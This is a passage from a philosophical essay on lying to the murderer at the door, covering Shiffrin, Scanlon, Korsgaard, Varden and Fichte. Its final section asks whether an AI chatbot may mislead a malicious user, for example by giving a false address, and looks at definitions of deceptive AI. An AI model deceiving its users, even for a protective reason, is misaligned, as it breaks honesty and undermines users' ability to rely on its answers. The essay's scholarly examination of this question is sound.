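Shiffrin replies with an account of reciprocity that she developed with the philosopher Barbara Herman. The members of a cooperative scheme publicly recognise one another as equals, each is expected to contribute, and most do. This does not imply that when one member fails to contribute, the others should withhold the same thing from him. Someone who does not buy medical insurance may deserve a fine, but doctors should still treat him. Shiffrin thinks a liar remains a political equal, though one "in bad standing", and that others should condemn what he did and encourage him to do better. Lying to him in return is wrong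 in itself, weakens trust for third parties, and makes it harder to bring him back into honest relations with others.

Under the law of war, too, an army can remain bound by a duty that its enemy has broken. Article 20 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids reprisals against the people and objects protected by its Part on the wounded and sick, so an army may not fire on enemy ambulances in retaliation for attacks on its own.

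Shiffrin's reply is stronger against lying as a punishment than against lying to prevent a murder, where the householder is trying to stop the man, not to repay a wrong. She says that a victim of battery should call the police and not strike back, unless striking back is essential to protect his body. But why may he not also tell an elaborate lie when that is essential? She could answer that a blow in self-defence leaves the attacker able to believe what people tell him, while a false offer of safe surrender does not. That is a good reason to forbid the false offer, but a much weaker one to forbid the story about the dead brother.

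She also accepts that if enough people stop cooperating, a scheme of reciprocity may collapse, and the obligations that depend on it may wither. In a note, she adds that sincerity is also a duty between people who have no such relations. So under a regime where officials lie all the time, the collapse of reciprocity would remove only one ground for the duty to be sincere.

### Police officers and negotiators

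Shiffrin's limits matter most to people who deal with criminals for a living. She criticises police and negotiators who lie to hostage-takers to get their victims released. In *Is Sincerity the First Virtue of Social Institutions?* (2019), Amanda Greene questions whether justified suspended contexts are the right framework for institutions at all, and denies that insincere practices necessarily compromise police efforts to gather knowledge. She asks why other important institutions may not suspend the presumption of truthfulness if a theatre may do so because it serves a valuable purpose.

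Shiffrin says that they might, depending on the specifics, but an important purpose is not enough. The suspension must also be compatible with the institution's other purposes and with a general expectation of truthfulness. She thinks the police fail this test because officers represent the law to the public. They explain to a suspect what her rights are, and to a drunk why he cannot lie down on the pavement. Greene regards this role as secondary to fighting crime. Shiffrin replies that a secondary purpose can still be necessary, and that police whom nobody trusts have to rely mainly on force.

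She also says that Greene partly misreads her as requiring full disclosure. In her view, an officer may decline to say what evidence the police have, but he must not say that a suspect's fingerprints are on the knife if he believes they are not.

The complicity argument gives sensible results for some police work. An officer guarding a witness may tell a hired killer that she is not in the building, for the same reason that the householder may give the murderer a false answer. The argument does not cover an officer who falsely tells a suspect that his fingerprints were found. The truth might help the suspect escape conviction, but telling him would not make the officer an accomplice to a crime that is already over. An undercover officer who joins a gang to stop a future murder has to pretend to help, which Shiffrin's limits forbid however many lives he saves.

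Greene's objection is strong here, because institutions can satisfy the demand for publicity more easily than householders. A legislature can debate undercover work, set rules for it and publish them. Shiffrin allows that a listener may understand a suspension either at the time or "in retrospect", and a gang member can work out at his trial what the officer was doing. So her case against police deception has to depend on the role of the police, and that role seems less relevant to an undercover officer, since the gang does not think he represents the law.

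Shiffrin's position is easier to defend in the case of hostage-takers than it first appears. A negotiator who falsely promises that nobody will press charges may free the hostages today. But if hostage-takers know that negotiators may lie about this, they have no reason to accept even a genuine offer. Greene would weigh sincerity against other valuable ends, including the safety of later hostages. Someone who rejects Shiffrin's strict rule could therefore still want negotiators to keep their word.

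### Thieves, bullies and unjust officials

The complicity argument doesn't require the crime to be murder. Suppose a bully asks a girl which way a smaller boy ran. Telling him would help him hurt the boy, so she may send him the wrong way without lying. That seems right. But suppose a man asks a colleague whether there is any milk in the office fridge, meaning to take someone else's. Telling him would contribute to a very small wrong. If that suspends the presumption of sincerity, many ordinary falsehoods are not lies.

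Shiffrin could reply that telling him about the milk is not seriously wrong, and that only information one "could not ethically provide" matters. She also has a reason to set a fairly high threshold. She objects in general to suspending sincerity for private purposes, because the occasions are so diffuse that listeners cannot tell when to trust what they hear. Petty wrongs are also diffuse in this way, while people rarely ask where to find someone they plan to kill. But then the seriousness of the wrong matters as well as complicity, and she does not say how serious it must be.

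The argument also has trouble when the wrongdoer questions his own victim. A thief who asks a woman where she keeps her jewellery is asking for help with a crime, but if she tells him, she does not become an accomplice in robbing herself. Handing over one's valuables is often sensible. The same problem arises if the hunted man opens the door himself and the murderer, who has never seen him, asks his name. Hardly anyone would forbid him to give a false one, yet it would be strange to say that he must do so to avoid complicity in his own murder. Shiffrin's suspended contexts also cover some falsehoods that protect the speaker's own safety, so she can excuse him on that ground instead.

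Coercion might provide that ground when the thief is armed. Hawley (2017) argues in *Coercion and Lies* that coercion can remove an apparent assertion's usual moral significance, so that it does not count as a lie, much as a gift made at gunpoint is not really a gift. She adds that coercion does not always make speaking falsely permissible. Her account would cover the woman with the jewellery, but it would hardly cover the girl whom the bully merely asks for directions.

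An unjust official is harder to classify than a thief, because he may have legal authority to ask. Varden treats this as the complication that a Nazi officer adds to Kant's example. The same difficulty arises when a mostly decent state has one bad law, and an officer comes to deport a family that the householder thinks should be allowed to stay. Telling the officer where they are may well make the householder complicit in an injustice if he is right, but a false answer obstructs a legitimate official if he is wrong. Shiffrin requires a justification that rests on moral arguments anyone could consider, so the householder's private conviction is not enough. But people can consider the same arguments and disagree, and the householder may then be unable to say whether he has lied until he has resolved a political dispute about immigration.

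### The wrong man at the door

Householders can also be mistaken about the facts. The angry man at the door may be the brother of the person hiding inside, and may have come to give a warning. If the suspension depends on what the caller really intends, a householder can never be sure whether he is about to lie. That is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks lying is always wrong.

If the suspension depends instead on what the householder believes, a nervous or prejudiced man who sees murderers everywhere could say false things to anyone he suspects without lying. Requiring the belief to be reasonable avoids that result. But a reasonable belief can be mistaken, and nobody can be complicit in a murder that no one is planning, so complicity cannot fully explain the suspension. The explanation has to be that it would be reckless to give a person's location to someone who seems so likely to kill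 him.

Recklessness comes in degrees. A man who asks a receptionist for a colleague's home address is almost certainly harmless, but he might be stalking the colleague, so a careful receptionist will not give it to him. That risk does not by itself justify giving him a false address, since a refusal protects the colleague just as well and does not mislead an innocent caller. So if risk can suspend the presumption of sincerity, it should do so only when there is strong evidence of serious danger, such as the householder has when the man is waving a sword. If the householder later learns that the man was the brother, he should tell him the truth at once, whether or not his first answer was a lie.

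### Complicity or forfeiture

Several of these cases are easier to settle with the forfeiture argument. The brother has done nothing to lose his claim to sincere speech, so the householder has lied to him. The man who wants the milk has forfeited very little of that claim. The hunted man may give a false name because the murderer has lost any claim against him, and we don't need to work out who is whose accomplice to reach that conclusion.

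But forfeiture also needs a limit. In self-defence, an attacker loses his protection only against the force needed to stop him. If claims to sincerity work the same way, the murderer loses his protection against whatever falsehoods are needed to stop him, which could include all four of the householder's statements. Someone who accepts forfeiture could still forbid the false offer of safety, just as the law of war lets soldiers kill and mislead their enemies but not abuse the white flag. It is much harder to see why such a person would forbid the offer to help search, or the statement about the dead brother, if a life depended on it.

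The limit that complicity sets does not change with the need in this way. However desperate the householder is, the murderer still does not want the householder's family history in order to find his victim. So complicity does limit the suspension better in the conversation Shiffrin had in mind, though it needs her public test to exclude the pretence of helping. It is worse at settling which other conversations are like that one, since it excludes the hunted man and, without some threshold, includes the milk thief. Shiffrin can add a threshold, and she can excuse the hunted man because his own safety is at stake. But self-protection has no obvious connection with the victim's whereabouts, so she would need a separate reason why he may give a false name but not invent a dead brother.

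## Explanations on which the false answer is a justified lie

Most people who approve of the false answer would call it a lie and say that the householder was right to tell it. They avoid having to say where a suspended context ends, or whether a hunted man can be an accomplice to his own murder, but they must explain why the duty not to lie gives way here and not whenever a lie would be useful.

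### Weighing the lie against the life

The simplest explanation, which Simpson suggests in place of Shiffrin's, is that the householder has a reason not to lie and a much stronger reason to save his friend. The legal scholar Leslie Kendrick, who debated the book with Shiffrin, asks how much speech matters. A reader can accept everything Shiffrin says about why sincere speech is valuable and still ask what happens when it conflicts with something else valuable, such as a life. Kendrick sees the appeal of a view that allows for such conflicts.

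Weighing justifies the lie by the reason the householder himself would give. If someone asked him afterwards why he said his friend was out, he would answer that the man was going to kill his friend, and he probably wouldn't mention complicity. Weighing also works well in the cases that were problems for Shiffrin's account. The hunted man may give a false name because his life depends on it. The colleague who is asked about the milk has almost no reason to lie, so she shouldn't. The lie to the angry brother who came with a warning was reasonable on the evidence, and the householder owes him an apology.

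Shiffrin resists weighing because she derives the ban from a public test of motives. A motive fails the test if acting on it would damage the conditions of moral agency, and the good that the liar hoped to do does not change that result. She does not add up benefits across people or tell anyone to produce as much good as possible.

This is harder to accept because the victim would lose all the conditions for moral agency if he were killed, so the value that Shiffrin starts from seems to support protecting him too. She could reply that people respect this value by acting on motives compatible with it, not by trying to maximize it. Many philosophers think about killing this way and would not kill one innocent person to save two. But few of them think that lying to a murderer wrongs him as killing an innocent person would, so the comparison doesn't show that the duty of sincerity is as strict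 as the duty not to kill.

Korsgaard objects to weighing for a different reason. On the common view, people may depart from their ordinary standards when keeping them would have "very bad" consequences. She objects that this leaves each person to decide how bad is bad enough, and that it raises the question of why slightly bad consequences should not justify a departure too.

A defender of weighing can accept that avoiding slightly bad consequences sometimes justifies a small lie, since most people already think so. A more serious problem is that the person weighing the consequences is the one who wants to lie. He may overestimate the danger or overlook that refusing to answer would have worked, and he can easily ignore the damage to trust because it is spread thinly over many people. A strict rule protects against this self-deception, but it has a very serious drawback if it also forbids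 the lie in the rare case where the danger is real and nothing else will help.

### Exceptions inside the duty

T. M. Scanlon builds the exception into the duty not to lie, so he does not have to weigh each lie separately. He holds that an action is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On his account, a principle against lying has exceptions where the listener has no good reason to want the information. The murderer wants to know where the victim is so that he can kill him, so he cannot reasonably object to a principle that lets the householder mislead him.

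The exception covers the householder's answer without any claim about complicity, so it also covers the hunted man's false name and the woman's false answer about her jewellery. It also sets part of the limit Shiffrin wants. A murderer has an excellent reason to want to know whether he will be safe if he surrenders, so the exception does not let the householder lie about that. But he has no obvious good reason to want the truth about the householder's family, so Scanlon's principle seems to allow the story about the dead brother, which Shiffrin forbids. The murderer might complain that the story plays on his sympathy, but the householder tells it to make him stop.

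The exception may also be too wide in another way, because it may cover a false answer to a neighbour who asks whether a woman is pregnant. The neighbour has no right to know, and if she only wants gossip, she may have no good reason to want to know either. Scanlon's test is still narrower than the old Catechism clause, because someone with no right to an answer may have a good reason to want one. For example, she may ask what a colleague earns because she is about to negotiate her own pay.

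In the gossip's case, a defender of the principle could say that everybody has a good reason to want honest answers, whatever made them ask. But then the murderer has that reason too, and the defender has to explain why it counts for less in his case. The natural explanation is that the victim has much more to lose, which brings back the weighing that the exception was meant to replace.

Scanlon also doubts that trust depends on a norm of truthfulness, which is a much deeper disagreement with Shiffrin. Everyday examples give his doubt some support. A traveller can believe a stranger's directions because the stranger has nothing to gain by misleading him, and a customer can believe a butcher who would lose business if the meat turned out to be bad. If people mostly trust one another for reasons like these, permitting a few lies to murderers does very little to threaten that trust.

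The doubt is less convincing in the case of enemies. A man surrounded by police knows that they have much to gain by misleading him, so their interests give him no reason to believe an offer of safe surrender. He needs another reason to think they would not lie about it. A norm of truthfulness could give him one, although a reputation for honoring such offers might work as well.

### The comparison with promises

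The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil suggests that a duty not to lie could resemble the duty to keep a promise. Coercion can void the duty to keep a promise, and other people's urgent interests limit it. Suppose a man has promised to lend a neighbour his car on Saturday. If the neighbour got the promise by threatening him, the man need not lend the car. If he promised freely but a child is badly hurt on Saturday morning, he may use the car to drive the child to hospital, even though the neighbour has done nothing wrong.

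These two grounds cover both versions of the murderer. The traditional pursuer has a drawn sword, so coercion may void the householder's duty to be truthful. When nobody threatens the speaker, as in Shiffrin's example of the neighbour, the victim's interest in staying alive limits the duty instead. Pallikkathayil's point about coercion is strongest for the threatened householder, the case that the complicity argument fitted badly.

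That point is also very close to Shiffrin's idea of suspension, and it draws on Hawley's account of coerced speech. If the householder's words carry no more obligation than a promise made at swordpoint, the murderer is not entitled to treat them as testimony. Shiffrin says the same about words in a justified suspended context. Someone who also agrees with Hawley that such speech is not lying no longer holds that the false answer is a justified lie.

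One can describe what the threatened man said about his car as a promise that does not bind him, or deny that he made a promise at all. Similarly, one can call the householder's answer a lie that breaks no duty, or deny that it was a lie. The comparison with promises does not settle which description to use, and the choice makes no difference to what the householder may do.

Coercion and complicity can each occur without the other, though. If a robber holds a knife to a man and demands, out of curiosity, to know how he voted, coercion could still void the duty to answer sincerely, but the complicity argument does not apply because the truth would not help with any crime. And if the murderer puts his sword away but still intends to kill, the coercion ends but Shiffrin's suspension continues.

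Coercion may also void too much of the householder's duty to be truthful. Suppose the murderer, still holding his sword, asks whether the police outside will shoot him if he gives up. Shiffrin wants him to be able to believe the answer, but he can't if his threat has voided the householder's duty to be truthful about everything. Pallikkathayil's other ground, the victim's urgent interests, doesn't settle the question either, because either a true answer or a false one might serve those interests best. A defender of the argument from coercion could say that a threat voids only the duties from which the coercer hopes to profit unjustly. That would restore the murderer's claim to the truth about surrender, but it would do so by considering his purpose, much as Shiffrin does.

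### An ideal that gives way to evil

Korsgaard keeps a strict ideal of honesty but denies that people must always live up to it. Her argument from Kant's formula of universal law permits the lie to a disguised murderer, but she thinks his Formula of Humanity forbids every lie. That formula requires people to treat one another as ends and never merely as means. Someone who borrows money on a false promise works out which statement will get the lender to hand it over, and so treats the lender's reasoning as a machine to be operated. A householder who lies to the murderer does the same to him, whatever the householder's motive.

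Kant took the two formulas to be equivalent. Korsgaard thinks they express the same idea about the value of rational beings but that the Formula of Humanity is stricter, and she uses the difference to build a two-level theory modelled on John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls first works out what justice would require if everybody complied with it and conditions were favourable. In worse conditions, those requirements become a goal to work towards. A very poor society, for example, might accept some temporary inequality if that would help make equal liberty a reality for everyone later. But no circumstances excuse falling below a certain minimum, because inequalities that do not benefit the people at the bottom are oppression.

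In Korsgaard's version, the Formula of Humanity sets the ideal and the Formula of Universal Law sets the minimum. People should ordinarily live up to the ideal, but not when doing so would make them tools of evil. In those cases, honesty becomes a goal that helps them choose the least objectionable way to resist. She points out that Kant reasoned like this about war. He wanted lasting peace, but he did not ask a nation to let its enemies overrun it, and he drew up rules for fighting that would leave peace possible.

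This gives a more definite condition for lying than "very bad" consequences. Someone may lie to the murderer because the murderer is using deceit or force, and lying to a liar is a form of self-defence. In his lectures, Kant called such a lie "a weapon of defense" for a speaker who cannot save himself by keeping silent. Korsgaard sees it as a virtue of her argument that it does not permit lying to people merely because one thinks their purposes are bad. It would not permit a householder who thinks every tax inspector serves an evil purpose to deceive one who asks his questions openly.

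Korsgaard also explains why a good person would tell the lie, not just why it is permitted. One reason is the duty to help others. Another is self-respect, since the householder owes it to himself not to let anyone use his honesty for a killing. But she thinks these are duties of virtue, which no court could enforce, and that Kant would not regard a truthful householder as implicated in the murder. On his view, telling the truth cannot be part of the crime. If Kant is right, Shiffrin's argument fails at its second step, where she says that willingly telling the murderer makes the householder complicit. However, Kant's claim is hard to believe when the householder is happy to give the killer the address.

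The parallel between lies and force is open to the objection that lying may be worse than coercion. In a note, Korsgaard says that Kant considered lying worse in itself, so it should be better to stop the murderer by force if one can. She quotes Cardinal Newman's advice to "knock the man down, and to call out for the police". James Edwin Mahon goes further, arguing that deception is morally worse than coercion and is never permissible just because coercion is. If he is right, a householder forced at swordpoint to answer the murderer cannot justify lying by saying that he would have been entitled to hit the man.

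Mahon's claim is less of a problem for Korsgaard when the murderer is in disguise, because she then answers deceit with deceit. The claim is also open to doubt because, as Korsgaard notes, force risks injuring someone, which is a separate wrong that a lie avoids. Most people would prefer a wasted train journey to the coast to a broken skull.

### Two stricter duties

Varden (2010) defends Kant by reading his essay as legal philosophy only. On this reading, justice as such forbids few lies. Each person has a right to act freely so long as others can do the same, and words by themselves seldom interfere with that right, since the listener may ignore them. A lie wrongs a particular person only if it damages his reputation or is part of making a contract with him. The false answer does neither, so it does not wrong the murderer, who himself wrongs the householder by forcing him to speak.

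The lie is still what Kant calls a formal wrong, and the liar has to answer for what follows. Varden compares the liar to someone whose false directions send a stranger into a dangerous neighbourhood, where he is robbed. The person who gave the directions neither intended nor foresaw the robbery, but he shares responsibility for it because he chose to mislead the stranger about the circumstances he was acting in. A householder who tells the truth does not get involved. Varden thinks the law has to leave him that option, because otherwise anybody who ran into his house would acquire a right to make him face an armed man and lie to him.

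She makes this less harsh by asking what the householder and his friend had agreed:

- If he promised to lie for his friend but never meant to, and then tells the murderer where the friend is, he is an accomplice.
- If he meant to keep the promise but was too frightened when the moment came, the law should not punish him.
- If he lies as they agreed, and the friend leaves the house anyway and runs into the murderer, the friend has taken that risk himself.

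People who hide someone have usually agreed on what to say, so Kant's alarming verdict about the friend who slips out would apply to few of them.

Varden's reading defends Kant against the charge that he cared more about the murderer than the victim, but it does not settle what the householder ought to do. A court may refuse to punish him for telling the truth even if it was not a decent thing to say. Her own evidence also suggests that the law sometimes treats telling the truth as taking part in the crime. She notes that after the Second World War no European legal system held people criminally responsible for telling the truth to Nazis who threatened them. But people who volunteered the whereabouts of those in hiding, unthreatened, were legally responsible for aiding the Nazis. Holding them responsible treats the willing disclosure of a true fact as help with a crime, which supports Shiffrin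 on the point that matters most to her.

Kant's younger contemporary J. G. Fichte gives the householder more guidance but also demands much more of him. *Getting at the Root of Evil* (Nisenbaum, 2025) gives a qualified defence of the position Fichte took in 1798, independently of Kant's essay. In Fichte's version, a man hides from an enemy with a drawn sword, and the enemy asks a bystander where he is. Fichte says the bystander should neither lie nor reveal where the man is. He should tell the enemy that he owes him no answer, advise him to give up his evil intention, and warn him that he will otherwise defend the victim at the risk of his own life.

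Fichte argues that lying is wrong because it interferes with freedom. To act freely, a person has to form an idea of what he wants to bring about and then do it, and false information prevents this. Each person has a duty to promote this freedom in everyone else, including enemies, so people should not lie to them and should correct mistakes that would lead them to act against their own ends. The aim is for everyone to do what is right because they see that it is right, and a lie that keeps a murderer from doing harm does not make him any better.

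Fichte thinks that people do evil because they fail to reflect on what they are doing. In Nisenbaum's example, a murderer is hunting a man over an unpaid debt. If the bystander shows him that he can step back even from justified anger, he may realise that killing the debtor will not get his money back, and agree to a repayment plan. Fichte hopes that the murderer will be "startled by your just and audacious resistance" and calm down. He suspects that philosophers who see no alternative to lying are afraid for themselves.

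That suspicion is unfair to many householders. A man might be willing to die for his friend and still see that if he loses the fight, the murderer will reach his friend anyway. Fichte could accept this risk partly because he believed that the world has a moral order in which good never comes from a lie. Nisenbaum admits that readers who do not share this belief may find Fichte's advice naive, especially if the man at the door is a Nazi officer.

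Nisenbaum therefore defends his diagnosis of evil by comparing it with Hannah Arendt's account of Adolf Eichmann, one of the organisers of the Holocaust, as a man unable to think. She argues that if thoughtlessness is at the root of evil, only an appeal to reflection can remove it, even if such appeals often fail. But the person hiding upstairs only needs the officer to leave. The householder could lie now and appeal to the officer's conscience once he is disarmed, so Nisenbaum would need to show that the lie spoils the later appeal. Shiffrin worries that elaborate deceptions could do this, but she does not extend the worry to "He is not here".

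### Regret, the neighbour and the stakes

These accounts agree more about the householder's answer than about related questions. They differ over whether he has anything to regret or repair afterwards, whether the unthreatened neighbour may also speak falsely, and whether the permission to lie grows as more lives are at risk. Few of these writers address every point, so some of the answers below are inferences from their principles.

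| Account | Is anything left to regret or repair? | May the neighbour speak falsely to an open murderer? | Does the permission grow with the stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiffrin | Not for the false answer itself | Yes | No |
| Simpson and Kendrick | Yes | Yes, if refusing would protect the victim less well | Yes |
| Scanlon | No, if the exception applies | Yes | No |
| Pallikkathayil | Possibly, where there was no coercion | Yes, because of the victim's urgent interests | To some extent |
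| Korsgaard | Yes, regret at falling short of the ideal | No, unless he forces her to answer | No |
| Varden | Yes, responsibility for bad results | The law does not require it | No |
| Nisenbaum | Nothing, since there is no lie | No | No |

Korsgaard thinks an advantage of her theory is that it explains why someone may regret having done the right thing. People identify with the ideal of honesty, so departing from it bothers them even when it is right to do so. Varden finds something similar among members of the wartime resistance, many of whom suffered from depression and nervous disorders later in life. On her Kantian account, they did not wrong the Nazis, but they had to act in ways that are wrong in general, and their distress reflects their commitment to morality.

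This is weaker evidence for a justified lie than it seems. The resisters had killed and injured people, which could haunt anybody, and Varden herself traces their distress to violence, not to lies. A householder might also regret having to deal with a murderer without thinking he had wronged the man. Shiffrin can explain that regret as easily as Korsgaard can. A feeling that the murderer is owed something, such as an apology, specifically for the words "He is not here" would count against Shiffrin. Some people may feel this slightly, but a slight feeling is weak support for a theory.

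The two views differ somewhat more clearly on why the householder should later correct the murderer's false belief. Suppose the murderer is in prison, still believes that the victim moved to the coast, and wants to send the victim a letter of apology. Someone who thinks the lie was outweighed can say that the danger has passed and the ordinary reason to correct him is as strong as ever. Shiffrin can reach nearly the same result, because she cares so much about a wrongdoer's chance to make amends. But she would base the correction on the murderer's present need for the truth, while on the other view the householder is also putting right his own lie.

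The accounts differ more sharply over the neighbour, who can refuse to answer and go indoors. Anyone who weighs reasons has to show that lying would do better than refusing. Often it would, since a refusal leaves the murderer searching the village, while a false report that the victim left by train may send him fifty miles away. For Scanlon, it should not matter that she could have refused, because the murderer has no good reason to want the information either way. Fichte would say that going indoors is not enough, because he thinks she has a duty to defend the victim.

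Korsgaard's answer is the least comfortable, because she tells the neighbour to refuse to answer just when the murderer has been frank about wanting to kill. An honest answer would make the neighbour a tool of evil however frank the murderer was, but her two-level theory still requires a lie to meet the minimum set by universal law. A lie to an open murderer fails that minimum if it has to be believed.

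Yet the neighbour may only want to conceal where the victim is. If five households on a lane all give the murderer the same answer, that can keep him from telling which one is hiding the victim, even if he believes none of them. The neighbour could then still achieve her purpose if everyone acted as she does. So Korsgaard could perhaps permit a false answer meant only to conceal, while still forbidding one that works only if it is believed, such as an answer meant to send the murderer to the coast.

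Weighing reasons is appealing when the stakes are very high. Suppose that a man is holding fifty children in a school and that only an elaborate story about his dying mother will bring him out. Anyone who weighs reasons can approve of the story, while Shiffrin has to call it a lie and forbid it. But the same reasoning would also justify a false promise of safety if enough children were inside, even though the next hostage-taker might then reject a true promise. Defenders of weighing can count those later victims too and conclude that such false promises are almost never justified, but they cannot rule them out entirely.

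Korsgaard avoids this by making the ideal give way according to the kind of wrong rather than its size. This creates a problem when the stakes are small. A colleague who invents a pretext for asking about the milk in the fridge is also practising deceit, so he has put himself in the same "morally unprotected position" as the murderer, and her argument gives no reason to think a lie to him is impermissible. She can say, as she does about the philanthropist, that it would be better to tell him that one knows what he is doing. Scanlon's exception has a similar problem, since the colleague has no good reason to want to know where someone else's milk is.

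If Shiffrin adds a threshold to exclude the milk thief, the stakes will help decide whether the householder may say anything false at all. But once he may, saving fifty lives would not permit any falsehood that saving one would not. Someone who weighs reasons will ask why the number of lives stops mattering at that point. Shiffrin's best answer is that the extra falsehoods would damage a channel of communication that the murderer and everyone else still need. That is persuasive for the promise of safety but much less so for the dying mother.

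## Whether an AI system could rely on the argument against a malicious user

An AI system can face something like the householder's problem. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is going to kill his former wife, who has moved away to escape him, and asks it for her address. The chatbot finds the address in public records. It can refuse to answer, or it can name a street at the other end of the country. If the householder did not lie when he said "He is not here", perhaps the chatbot would not lie by naming the wrong street. But Shiffrin wrote about people, and an AI system differs from a householder in ways that affect nearly every step of her argument.

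### Complicity and the option of silence

The claim about complicity is the easiest to apply to an AI system. A neighbour who gave the man the address would be helping with a murder, and so would anyone who supplied it through a computer. A program may not be the kind of thing that can be an accomplice, but the company that runs it can be, and the argument requires only that nobody may supply the information. The claim is weaker for the many general factual questions that people ask AI systems. Unlike the address, which helps one man find one woman, an explanation of how door locks work helps locksmiths and people who have lost their keys as well as burglars. Someone who explains locks to a burglar is complicit only if he knows what the burglar intends.

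Even when the user's malicious purpose is clear, the need to avoid complicity rules out a true answer but does not by itself permit a false one. Kant's householder had to say yes or no, but an AI system can usually decline to answer. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), an early proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI, would forbid a system to state falsehoods but would almost never require it to reveal anything. Anthropic's principles for its model Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), similarly rule out nearly all lies but let Claude decline to share information.

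Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, turned the dispute between Kant and Constant into a computer program and tested it on Sartre's story *The Wall*. In the story, fascist interrogators in the Spanish Civil War demand that their prisoner Pablo tell them where his comrade Ramon is hiding. The program lets Pablo stay silent but includes the possibility that the interrogators will harm him if he does. A user cannot physically hurt a chatbot for refusing to answer, so the chatbot is in the position of Shiffrin's neighbour, who can go indoors. Like her, it cannot claim that it had to say something, so a false answer needs the further defence that publicly permitting such answers would not make speech in general less reliable.

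### When a refusal gives the answer away

Augustine saw that silence can reveal a fugitive's location if the question is specific enough. Suppose a hotel's booking assistant says "no" when a caller asks about someone who is not staying there, but declines to answer when the person is. Anyone who knows this can infer from a refusal that the person is there.

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in databases that hold confidential records. Biskup and Weibert consider a database that must hide whether a particular person has AIDS. They assume that the user knows which facts are secret and how the program decides when to refuse. It must always seem possible to the user that the person does not have the disease, so the program must sometimes refuse even when the true answer would be harmless. Under this assumption, which resembles Shiffrin's publicity condition, refusals can still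 protect a secret. Researchers have not settled on refusal alone, however, and *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that protects secrets either by rejecting queries or by adjusting the responses.

The hotel can solve its problem by having the assistant decline every question about who is staying there. Evans and colleagues call this "glomarisation" and think it can protect privacy without any falsehoods if the system does it consistently. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Meta-Honesty* that people cannot do it consistently, because they could have something to hide in too many possible situations, and that it fails in practice when Nazis are at the door. Both objections are more serious for a person than for a booking assistant, which can refuse the same kind of question thousands of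 times a day without anyone finding it odd. However, the assistant would also have to refuse to answer a guest's sister.

When a user asks for a method, such as how to make a poison, a refusal usually gives nothing away. But a refusal can give something away when he describes his own plan and asks whether it would work. If a system points out the mistakes in bad plans and refuses to discuss good ones, the user can tell from its response whether his plan would work, so the system should refuse to discuss either kind.

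A false answer is hardest to avoid when earlier answers have set a pattern. If the assistant has truthfully told a caller that a guest is not at four of a chain's hotels, refusing to answer about the fifth reveals that the guest is there. The same problem arose on the lane with five houses, but the hotel chain, unlike the people on the lane, could have prevented it by choosing a better rule before anyone called.

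### Whether a system without beliefs can be sincere

Shiffrin defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker is aware of not believing, so it matters whether an AI system believes anything. *Would AI Lie to You?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports the computer scientist Hendler's argument that an AI system cannot lie because lying requires an intention and the system has none. If he is right, the false address is not a lie, but the man's murderous purpose is not the reason, since giving the woman's mother a false address would not be a lie either.

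For many systems, the question may have no clear answer yet. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers can sometimes determine what a system assesses to be true, and can then define dishonesty as stating what it "believes" to be false. When they cannot, honesty is "operationally undefined". Icard and colleagues' program treats any claim that a speaker's beliefs do not support as one the speaker believes is false, so it cannot represent a speaker with no view either way. A language model that produces a plausible address without having looked one up might be such a speaker.

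Other definitions try not to rely on beliefs. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls an algorithm deceptive if it causes someone to accept a falsehood but does not itself operate as though the falsehood were true. The false address fits this definition, because the system found the real one and steered the man away from it. Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a false statement that is strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. The false address is meant to benefit the woman, so it may not be a lie by their definition. But it would still violate their proposed standard, which forbids statements that a system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false, whatever its reason.

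These definitions suggest that the presumption of sincerity, if it applies to AI at all, has to be based on what users are entitled to rely on. Shiffrin's main reason for the presumption is that speech gives people access to one another's minds, and that reason doesn't apply if the system has no mind. But her point that people have to pool what they know still applies, because many people now get some of that knowledge from AI systems. Someone who asks which medicines are dangerous to take together is entitled to an answer that reflects the best information the system has, whether or not the system believes it.

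Wrongdoers sometimes need reliable answers too. The man who wants to kill his former wife might next ask whether a helpline would report him to the police, and his decision to call could depend on whether he believes the reply. So a malicious user has a claim to reliable answers that his purpose could suspend, and there is some reason to keep the suspension narrow.

### What a false answer might achieve

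The case for letting the system mislead him is that a refusal does little to stop a determined man. He knows he has not got what he wanted, so he can reword the question or try another system. A false address may end his search. While he is travelling to the wrong city, his former wife may hear of the threat and move again. Someone who regards the householder's answer as a justified lie can make this argument while accepting that the system's answer is also a lie.

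*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* (Kim et al., 2021) is an early argument that a chatbot that never lies can be worse than one that lies in the right places. In its example of a used-car sale, the dealer says that nobody in the area can buy the car for less than $25,000 and then offers it for $24,500, while the buyer understates her budget. Neither acts wrongly, because neither invites the other to trust these figures. A dealer who truthfully insists that his first price is his lowest may even lose the sale, because the buyer thinks he is bluffing. But a dealer who falsely says that mechanics have recently certified the airbags does act wrongly, because he invites the buyer's trust and betrays it.

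This test does not support the false address. A bluff about price is innocent because the other side knows not to take it literally, but a false address works only if the murderer believes it. Kim and colleagues also warn that people may trust a chatbot on every subject, including price, and that it lacks the facial expressions and gestures that help people judge whether a human negotiator is inviting trust. The test also depends on local custom, so they expect the same bluff to be acceptable in the United States and wrong in a Scandinavian country. What the listener plans to do with the answer is not part of the test. On their account, a false answer that fools a malicious user is normally a breach of trust, however good the reason for it.

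A false answer also has to be harmless, which is hard to ensure. Someone else may live at the false address the murderer is given. In *The Wall*, Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house, and he sends the interrogators to the cemetery to mislead them. But Ramon has gone to the cemetery, where they find him and kill him. Icard and colleagues call this an "erroneous lie", a dishonest statement that happens to be true. Similarly, an AI system that tries to describe a method that will not work could mistakenly describe one that does, a risk it avoids by refusing.

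### One answer in a million conversations

The householder decides what to say to one man on one occasion. An AI system applies much the same dispositions in every conversation, so if it decides to mislead this man, it is in effect adopting a policy of misleading everyone who looks like him to the system.

Suppose a million people use a system and 1,000 of them are malicious. Suppose also that a detector catches 95 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

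| | Malicious users | Honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 |

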